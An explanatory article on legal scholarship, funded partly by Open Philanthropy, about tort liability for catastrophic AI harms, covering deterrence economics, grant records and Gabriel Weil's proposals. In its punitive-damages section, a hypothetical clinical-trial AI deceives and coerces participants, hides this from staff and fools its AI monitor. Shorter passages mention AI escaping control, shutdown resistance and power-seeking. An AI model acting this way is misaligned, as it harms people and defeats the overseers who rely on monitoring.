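# Philanthropically Funded Legal Scholarship on Tort Liability for Catastrophic AI Harms

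## How tort law deters harm, and why catastrophes are a hard case

Since about 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) and organizations it funds have supported legal research on whether the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models should pay for catastrophic harm. The research concerns tort law, which lets someone who suffers a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, sue for money. Tort law covers car accidents, medical malpractice, trespass and injuries from defective products. Judges developed most of it case by case, and it applies to a new technology without a new statute. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it will therefore largely govern the most advanced AI models until legislatures adopt stronger rules.

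The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person or company sued is the defendant. A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to cover the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish or deter.

Scholars disagree about whether tort law is mainly for justice between the injurer and the victim, compensation, or deterrence. The writing on AI catastrophes is mostly about deterrence. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, justifies this focus by arguing that preventing something like a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than fairness between two parties to a lawsuit. The tools for analyzing deterrence come from economics, above all from the work of Steven Shavell at Harvard Law School.

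### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

The usual standard for accidents is negligence. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts decide what care is reasonable partly by weighing the risk against the cost of avoiding it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P the probability of a loss without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $1,000 guard rail would remove a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury. PL is $2,000, so leaving out the rail is negligent. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that judges rarely calculate like this, but their rulings follow roughly the same pattern.

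Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. In the standard example, blasting, a firm that demolishes a building with dynamite pays if rubble hits a passer-by. The owner of a pet tiger likewise pays if it bites a neighbor. American courts keep this rule for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, and they generally require that the activity be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell disputes the second requirement in his 2018 paper, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

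Product liability is a separate set of rules for those who make or sell defective products. A product can be defective in three ways:

- **Manufacturing:** one unit came out wrong, like a single bottle with a crack in the glass.
- **Design:** every unit carries the same danger, and the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost.
- **Warning:** the maker could have told users about a risk at reasonable cost and did not.

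Shavell points out that courts judge product designs and warnings by what amounts to a negligence test, even though lawyers often describe product liability as strict. Some courts instead ask whether a design was as safe as consumers expect, which is closer to true strict liability. The test for designs matters for AI because a model's bad behavior will usually be present in every copy, so a plaintiff would probably have to challenge its design. The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a "product" at all. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

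### How a duty to pay changes behavior

An external cost is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. If a company sells access to an AI model and the customer's use of it injures a third person, neither the seller nor the buyer bears the cost of the injury, and the price does not reflect it. As a result, the company will sell too much and spend too little on safety. A duty to pay for the harm makes that cost one of the company's own expenses.

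Tort law works best when the harm is concentrated and someone can trace it to its source. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, contrasts a driver who hits a pedestrian with a driver whose exhaust slightly harms millions of people. A lawsuit is suited to the first case, while a fuel tax is better for the second. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he explains that he expects many AI harms to resemble the pedestrian case because investigators could often trace them to a specific system and company.

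Shavell's textbook treatment uses a numerical example to compare strict liability with negligence. An activity can cause an accident with losses of 100. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society.

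Both rules lead the injurer to take moderate care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears the cost of both care and expected harm, so it chooses the level of care with the lowest total, 13. Under negligence, if courts treat moderate care as reasonable, an injurer who takes it spends 3 and owes no damages, while one who takes no care expects to pay 15.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of the activity they lead people to undertake, a distinction Shavell introduced in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Moderate care costs 3 per round of the activity and still leaves an expected harm of 10. Each extra round brings less benefit than the one before.

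| Rounds of activity | Benefit to injurer | Cost of care | Expected harm to others | Injurer's net gain under negligence | Injurer's net gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 54 | **34** |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | **60** | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 59 | 19 |

The last column is also society's net gain, since it counts the harm to others, and it peaks at two rounds. A careful injurer under the negligence rule goes on to a third, because the extra benefit of 9 exceeds the extra 3 spent on care and the extra 10 in expected harm falls on others. The difference is trivial for mowing a lawn but large for blasting, where serious danger remains after every precaution.

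Courts could in principle close this gap by asking whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. They seldom do, because they would need to know how much the activity was worth to the defendant and how often it took place. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a plaintiff might show that an AI developer skipped a standard safety test, but would struggle to show that the developer was negligent simply for training and releasing the model. Shavell notes, however, that a court may find negligence in the mere choice to do something very dangerous for an obviously small benefit, such as driving an icy mountain road for no good reason. Training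 and releasing a commercially valuable AI model is unlikely to fit that description.

Negligence also handles safety research poorly. To find a company negligent for not investigating a danger, a court must judge whether research that nobody did would have been worth its cost. Shavell adds that negligence can discourage research, because starting it may create evidence that a safer option existed. A strictly liable company has a reason to do any research that is likely to save more in damages than it costs, whether or not a court could have identified that research. Weil strongly emphasizes this point, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best current practice and still release something dangerous.

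The case for strict liability is weaker than the table suggests. In Shavell's example, the injurer receives all the benefits of the activity. Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers do not, since a model that helps defenders find software flaws, for instance, may benefit many people who never pay for it. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back models that would do more good than harm. The economic models also assume that people calculate expected costs and respond to them, and Shavell describes the empirical research on how liability affects accidents as "somewhat limited."

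### When the harm exceeds the ability to pay

Everything so far assumes that the injurer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes injurers who cannot, known as "judgment-proof" injurers. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how much care they take.

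The same is true of large companies if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, with no insurance, has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has a financial reason to care about only one-hundredth of the risk it creates. If a $500 million safety measure halved the chance of disaster, it would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion, but the company would lose money by adopting it because its own expected loss would fall by only $50 million.

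The socially optimal level of care *x* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, so the size of *L* does not affect its choice of care. Shavell therefore expects incentives to be weakest for precautions that matter only in the worst accidents, such as an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor core. In the example above, a measure that shrank the harm from $1 trillion to $20 billion would save the company nothing.

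Shavell's analysis shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, an awkward result for advocates of strict liability. Suppose the injurer in the earlier example, where the accident causes losses of 100, has assets of only 50. Under strict liability, taking no care costs the injurer an expected 7.5 (15% of 50), while moderate care costs 8 (3 for the care plus 10% of 50), so the injurer takes no care. Under negligence, moderate care costs only 3 because it removes liability, so the injurer takes it. With these numbers, negligence induces moderate care from anyone with assets above 20, while strict liability does so only for assets above 60. This advantage depends on a court being able to say which precaution was required. If nobody knows what would prevent an AI catastrophe, a developer can meet the negligence standard and leave much of the danger in place.

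Insurance can raise the amount a company is able to pay, but only up to a limit. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he understands that current policies top out at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculates that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, but Weil agrees with the order of magnitude. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Weil's own paper treats harm as uninsurable only above a much higher limit, $1 trillion, and he regards the true figure as an open question. The prospect of a government rescue could weaken incentives further. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company that expects a bailout has a cap on its losses, much as a judgment-proof company does.

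Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lesser disaster could still leave no functioning court to order payment. A company's expected payment for such an event is therefore zero, however rich or well insured it is. Weil accepts that the risk to executives' own lives gives them some reason for caution. But they would not feel the loss of eight billion other people as their own, so their incentive falls far short of the harm.

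### What "catastrophic" means

This literature has no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. Weil's main paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses harm "up to and including human extinction," and his usual example of a smaller catastrophe is the death of a million people. Ramakrishnan's examples start lower, with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that kills thousands or destroys billions of dollars of property.

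This scholarship mostly considers two kinds of catastrophe. People might misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon or shut down a major city's power grid, or an AI system might act against the wishes of its developers and users, perhaps by deceiving them until it can escape their control. The scholarship usually leaves out election interference and misinformation because no particular person would have a claim to bring. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is a grave harm, but a court can order compensation for it, so it does not raise the same problem.

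The deterrent effect of tort liability depends on whether anyone could actually collect the damages. A developer might be able to pay for a cyberattack that cost $5 billion, but Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation. This forecast matters because someone who thinks such disasters are vanishingly unlikely has little reason to go beyond ordinary compensatory damages.

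Weil's framework has three main instruments. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm from dangerous AI systems without proof of carelessness, so they would have to consider the risk when deciding whether to build or release one. Punitive damages would apply after a near miss, a harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one could easily have happened. They would charge the developer for the uninsurable risk it took. Compulsory insurance would require a developer to find an insurer willing to cover a system before training or releasing it, with the required coverage rising with the system's dangerous capabilities.

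## The grants: who paid for the research, and how much

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy picks the recipients, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, usually makes the payment. Both organizations publish notices of individual grants that give the amount and describe the purpose in a sentence or two. The smallest grant covered here was the only one specifically for a leading author on AI liability.

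### Gabriel Weil and the fellowship that came first

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $19,783 to the Touro College & University System for Weil's legal research on AI governance, but gives no date for the award. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he used the money for a research assistant, extra travel and other research expenses. The profile, written while Weil was still spending the grant, must date from 2024, since it refers to his 2023 fellowship as "last summer" and mentions press coverage of his main paper, which he released in January 2024.

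Weil did most of the work on the paper before the grant. He writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the 80-page article took him about six months to research and write, so he probably started around the summer of 2023. The grant may have arrived while he was finishing the paper or after it came out, so it is unlikely to have given him the idea.

A fellowship more plausibly supported Weil's research. In the summer of 2023 he joined Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a program that pairs researchers from other fields with mentors in AI safety. He told AXRP that he was the only lawyer in a group of about 15 to 20. His mentor was Alan Chan of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The fellows spent the second half of the summer working together in Prague. Weil credits the program with helping him learn the technical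 side of AI risk. He also found there that non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI without engaging with existing tort law.

Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* dates that support to March 2023, a few months before Weil, a torts professor, took part in the fellowship and first worked on AI. Divided evenly among 15 to 20 fellows, the money comes to roughly $12,000 to $16,000 each, less than the later grant to Touro.

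The fellowship is only part of the explanation. Weil had been loosely connected for years with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. Weil had known about the problem for over a decade without seeing what a lawyer could contribute. He also taught torts, and his earlier work on climate policy dealt with the similar question of how to make polluters bear the cost of harm to others.

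Weil's ties to funded organizations have grown since then. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that Open Philanthropy has also supported, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow on its page *Prof Gabriel Weil*. By February 2026, he was on the board of Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. That organization has received more than $1.9 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, most of it in April 2025. Weil also regularly advises legislators on AI policy.

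### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project, which set out to identify the most important subjects for legal research. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the organization to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, gives the founding year as 2020 and attributes the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school two years earlier. The project at first studied a range of subjects, including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. Its leaders then concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, dropped the other subjects and changed the project's name.

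Open Philanthropy's first known grant to the group had little to do with AI liability. In February 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project — Litigation Research*, Open Philanthropy recommended $34,000 for research on promising lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. That August it recommended $75,000 for a summer research fellowship in law and AI, still under the group's old name. It also recommended $170,000 in general support, in an undated notice that describes the group's work as legal research to reduce existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats.

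These three grants total $279,000. Other funders close to effective altruism had already given much more. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $260,000 and EA Funds over $130,000.

LawAI's current funders are harder to identify. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a funding profile compiled from US tax filings, lists a payment of $4,974,689 in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages charitable accounts for donors and makes grants on their advice, so its name does not show whose money it was. The payment is about 90% of the $5.5 million in grants that the filings show for 2021 to 2024.

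One hint about the donor is that the same trust paid the group $34,000 in 2023, exactly the amount of Open Philanthropy's litigation grant that year. Open Philanthropy may have sent some of its grants through the trust. But the trust serves many donors, and one matching sum is weak evidence of who funded a payment nearly 150 times as large.

### The larger grants to institutions

Open Philanthropy was funding legal work on AI well before anyone had written about chatbots and tort law. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017. Professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops on AI policy. The stated purpose was broad and did not mention liability. Open Philanthropy later granted $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build up AI law as an academic field, and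 that grant's stated purpose did not mention liability either.

People connected with three other recipients wrote about liability or promoted legislation. The RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organization, published a primer on AI and US tort law whose lead author was Ketan Ramakrishnan. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote with Ramakrishnan on the limits of tort law. The Center for AI Safety does technical research and advocacy, and its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

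| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Fellows, research and meetings on AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| Touro | Not given | $19,783 | Weil's research on AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| PIBBSS | March 2023 | $239,000 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| PIBBSS | April 2025 | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship (three grants) | Good Ventures |
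| Legal Priorities Project | February 2023 | $34,000 | Litigation research | Good Ventures |
| Legal Priorities Project | August 2023 | $75,000 | Summer fellowship in law and AI | Open Philanthropy |
| Legal Priorities Project | Not given | $170,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Vista Institute | Not given | $846,265 | Operations and building the field | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
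| Center for AI Safety | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
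| RAND | April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | August 2024 | $3,400,000 | Forecasting platform | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Several programs, including policy training and China studies | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | November 2024 | $600,000 | General support over three years | Open Philanthropy |

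The table understates the funding for RAND and GovAI. The RAND gifts listed for 2023 and 2024 total $27.9 million, but Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures in those two years, including a $10 million payment in 2023 that is missing from the table. For GovAI, Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* mentions another grant that month and support in October 2024, but gives no amounts.

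The Center for AI Safety received about $12.5 million in under a year. Open Philanthropy then ended its regular support with an "exit grant" meant to cover roughly one year of operations from October 2023. The California legislature debated SB 1047 during that year, but the grants went to the research center, and their stated purposes did not include sponsoring a bill.

Every dated grant in the table came before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The funder still seems to be interested in liability. The grant-listing site Granted AI describes a Coefficient Giving call for AI governance proposals on six subjects, one of which is legal frameworks for accountability and liability. The listing names no recipients, and the call may already have closed.

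### What the money can explain

RAND received about 2,000 times as much from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 as Touro received for Weil's research, but those sums do not measure support for liability. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the gifts listed under emerging technology and security policy, and he used them for such things as a training program and a research fund. Such money can pay the salaries of people who later write about torts, but a grant notice does not show which papers would not have been written without it.

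The fellowships are easier to connect to particular work. Weil says PIBBSS led him to the subject. LawAI calls its research fellowships a leading way into AI law and policy, and says former participants now hold senior positions in the US government, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies. A program like this may affect policy more than a grant for a single article, because it trains people who can use the arguments for years.

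The funded work reaches different conclusions about the law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability is the better tool because it directly addresses the core problem of AI companies imposing risks on others. LawAI republished his reply and has also published critics of relying on liability. Two years later, Ramakrishnan defended negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, against Weil's preference for strict liability.

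The disagreement is among people who know each other. In his acknowledgments, Ramakrishnan thanks Weil, along with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, a longtime researcher there. He also thanks Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy before running the Future Fund, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The long list includes eminent tort scholars such as John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, as well as Dean Ball, a prominent skeptic of AI regulation. Thanks for comments are evidence that he discussed the work with these people, but not that any of them paid for it.

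Weil and Ramakrishnan both think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the law should prepare for it now. If philanthropic money has shaped this literature, it has probably done so by drawing more scholars to the problem rather than by determining whether they favor negligence or strict liability.

Critics of Open Philanthropy have made a similar point about AI policy in general. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward speculative long-term dangers and away from rules on harms that AI was already causing. They also pointed to the funder's ties to leading AI companies. That December, he reported that RAND, which had received more than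 $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft reporting requirements for powerful AI models in President Biden's executive order on AI.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the Horizon fellows. LawAI describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes its independence seriously. These replies address the charge that a funder dictates what people say, but they do less to address the worry about priorities, because a funder can influence a debate by choosing which organizations can afford to hire. On liability, the suspicion that the network serves AI companies fits poorly with Weil's proposals, which would make those companies pay more.

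Much of the important scholarship has no known connection to this money. Shavell began his work on liability decades before Open Philanthropy existed. Mark Geistfeld, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin were writing about tort law and self-driving cars before the current wave of AI models, and Catherine Sharkey has applied product liability to AI medical devices. None of these scholars is named in the grants above, and neither is Renee Henson, who argued in the *Temple Law Review* in 2024 that courts should treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability to the catastrophic harms it causes.

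## Gabriel Weil's proposal: strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil released his main paper as a draft in January 2024. Ramakrishnan cites it under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. The proposal still has the same three instruments, and Harvard (2026) announced a February 2026 talk by Weil on strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Of the three, strict liability would depart least from existing law.

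### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts already apply strict liability to blasting and pet tigers, and Weil wants them to treat the training and deployment of frontier models the same way. The test he uses comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. State courts do not have to follow it, but they often do. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

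1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common usage.

Weil considers the second condition easy to meet, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. The first is harder. He argues that reasonable care may not bring the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend) below the "highly significant" level. He expects this claim to be controversial. He also concedes that a mechanical application of existing doctrine would probably not produce strict liability, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation." Even so, he thinks courts should take that step if the evidence of extinction risk persuades them, since the doctrine exists for activities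 that stay dangerous despite care. Henson makes the related argument in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI's creators admit even they do not know what it can do.

One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. Weil told AXRP that strict liability would apply to each company whose step was abnormally dangerous, and that a judge would decide which steps were. In most states the victim could collect the full sum from any one of the liable companies, and that company could seek contributions from the others.

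Ramakrishnan doubts that the doctrine will extend this far. He argues that the activity will become harder to call uncommon as more developers learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Under the older Restatement (Second), common usage is only one of six factors, so courts that still follow it have more discretion to impose strict liability even if the activity becomes common.

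Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things. They reason that the danger comes from improper use of a gun, not from its sale. This objection is strongest when a customer misuses a model, for example to build a weapon, and weaker when a developer's own system acts against everyone's wishes, because the harm then doesn't result from a buyer's misuse.

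Ramakrishnan's third difficulty is deciding which models count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own may seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, does too. He argues that these abilities differ only in how much risk they create and what might justify that risk, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

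Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to handle the benefits of AI that developers cannot capture. Weil would subsidize valuable work and keep liability strict. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect a developer's decisions about particular answers. If a company must pay whenever someone uses dosage information from its model for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model withhold that information from everyone, however large the subsidy.

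In July 2026, Weil returned to strict liability in an unpublished manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some AI failures arise from behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. A negligence claim would then fail, because the plaintiff could not name a reasonable precaution the developer had skipped. Ramakrishnan responds that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI company that had defended itself in court by arguing that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to prevent.

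*Lance* gives plaintiffs only limited help. Unlike a drug that nobody should take, a frontier model can be useful to millions of people, and a jury would have to decide that its risks outweighed all those benefits. Weil's argument therefore remains persuasive for valuable models with a small chance of causing disaster, the ones that concern him most.

Strict liability alone would still do little to deter disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan sees this as an argument for negligence, while Weil would use punitive damages after a smaller accident to charge the company for the risk of a larger one. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Weil's damages would reflect an expected harm of $10 billion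 for the safer model and $50 billion for the riskier one, giving the company a reason to choose the safer one.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, hides this from the staff, and fools a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The company must have thought the system was safe, or it would not have deployed it. But Weil argues that the company could not have been confident that a failure would be this small. A more ambitious or patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

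Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and the company would pay $2.01 billion in all.

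Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

- **S** is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total harm that the company could pay for, across all victims.
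- **EP** is the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the uninsurable risk.
- **EA** is the average elasticity across all the harms in CT.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each plaintiff suffered 1/100 of the compensable harm. All the injuries are of the same kind, so EP equals EA and the last term is 1. The result is $20 million for each plaintiff.

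The elasticity matters when one system causes different kinds of harm. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose the elasticity for the deception was 1, and the system had also caused $10 million of harm through simple dosage errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity would be 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of the dosage errors about $333 million. The company would have more reason to fix the deception, which is the better sign of a catastrophic risk.

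The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only divide the money among plaintiffs. Even if every harm the system caused had only a weak connection to catastrophe, the company would still owe all of N under the formula. Weil has said elsewhere that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk. A court would have to apply that limit separately from the formula.

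N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system is capable of it and, if so, how likely it would be to do it. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for N, since the list might be incomplete. Experts could also look for more general warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and power-seeking.

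The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the company trained or deployed the system. Under Weil's rule, the near miss could help experts decide which dangers to examine, but they could not raise their probability estimates just because it happened. In the AXRP interview he allowed slightly more use of the accident, saying that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer knew or should have known. Jurors may find it hard to consider an accident for these purposes but ignore it when estimating the risk.

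### If the near miss was itself unlikely

The clinical-trial calculation works only if the near miss was certain to happen. Suppose that, when the company deployed the system, such an incident had only a 10% chance. The company would expect to pay 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, so it would have a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the uninsurable risk.

Whether the formula corrects for this depends on what CT means, and Weil's post describes it in two ways. It first defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm. If the trial was the only way the system could cause compensable harm, CT is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each plaintiff's $100,000 is then a tenth of CT, so each receives $200 million, and all 100 together receive $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying that amount costs the company $2 billion on average, so the correction is exact.

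Later in the same post, Weil writes that estimating CT means estimating how much compensable harm the system has "actually done." Under that definition, CT is $10 million, the award stays at $2 billion, and the formula makes no correction. His worked example uses this second meaning.

| Chance of the near miss | Award if CT is harm actually done | Company's expected payment | Award if CT is expected harm | Company's expected payment |
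|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $40 billion | $2 billion |

The two meanings also create different incentives. Suppose a company trains its model to hide the kind of deception seen in the trial, which cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The company's expected punitive damages fall by half if CT is the harm actually done, but stay at $2 billion if CT is expected harm. Weil intends the second result, since he says measures that reduce CT without reducing N should not lower expected punitive damages. He should therefore use expected harm throughout.

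Another problem with using expected harm is that the company has to be able to pay the larger award. Twenty billion dollars is twice the largest insurance policy that Weil believes companies can currently buy. If a company could pay only $10 billion, its expected payment would be $1 billion with a 10% chance of the near miss and $500 million with a 5% chance, so hiding the warning signs would again save it money.

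In his *Noema* essay, Weil describes this limit as a ratio. If 1,000 near misses are likely for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company can insure. The multiple falls to 10 if only 10 near misses are likely. A 10% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe make a ratio of 50. If a company can insure at most $10 billion, punitive damages could then cover a catastrophe of $500 billion, half the size of the one in the example.

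### Two earlier ideas

In 1998, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell addressed a similar problem, that some injurers escape paying because their victims do not know who harmed them or do not sue. They argued that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If a company causes $1 million of harm and has to pay only one time in ten, a court that holds it liable should order $10 million. Weil's formula makes the same correction if CT is expected harm, dividing $2 billion by 10% to get $20 billion.

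Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier applies to harm that has already happened. It cannot be applied directly to human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages, so multiplying them would deter no one. Weil's innovation is to charge for the extinction risk through damages for a smaller harm. He is realistic about his chances in court, and told AXRP that judges had not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's proposal, although both scholars were much more prestigious than he was.

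The closest earlier idea for AI came from the economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post on "foom liability." ("Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself beyond human control.) Hanson proposed a checklist of danger signs and a formula for damages. If an AI system caused harm, the formula would multiply the damages by a set number once for each sign present. If that number were 3, four signs would multiply the damages by 81 and five by 243. The $10 million clinical trial would cost the company $810 million with four signs and $2.43 billion with five.

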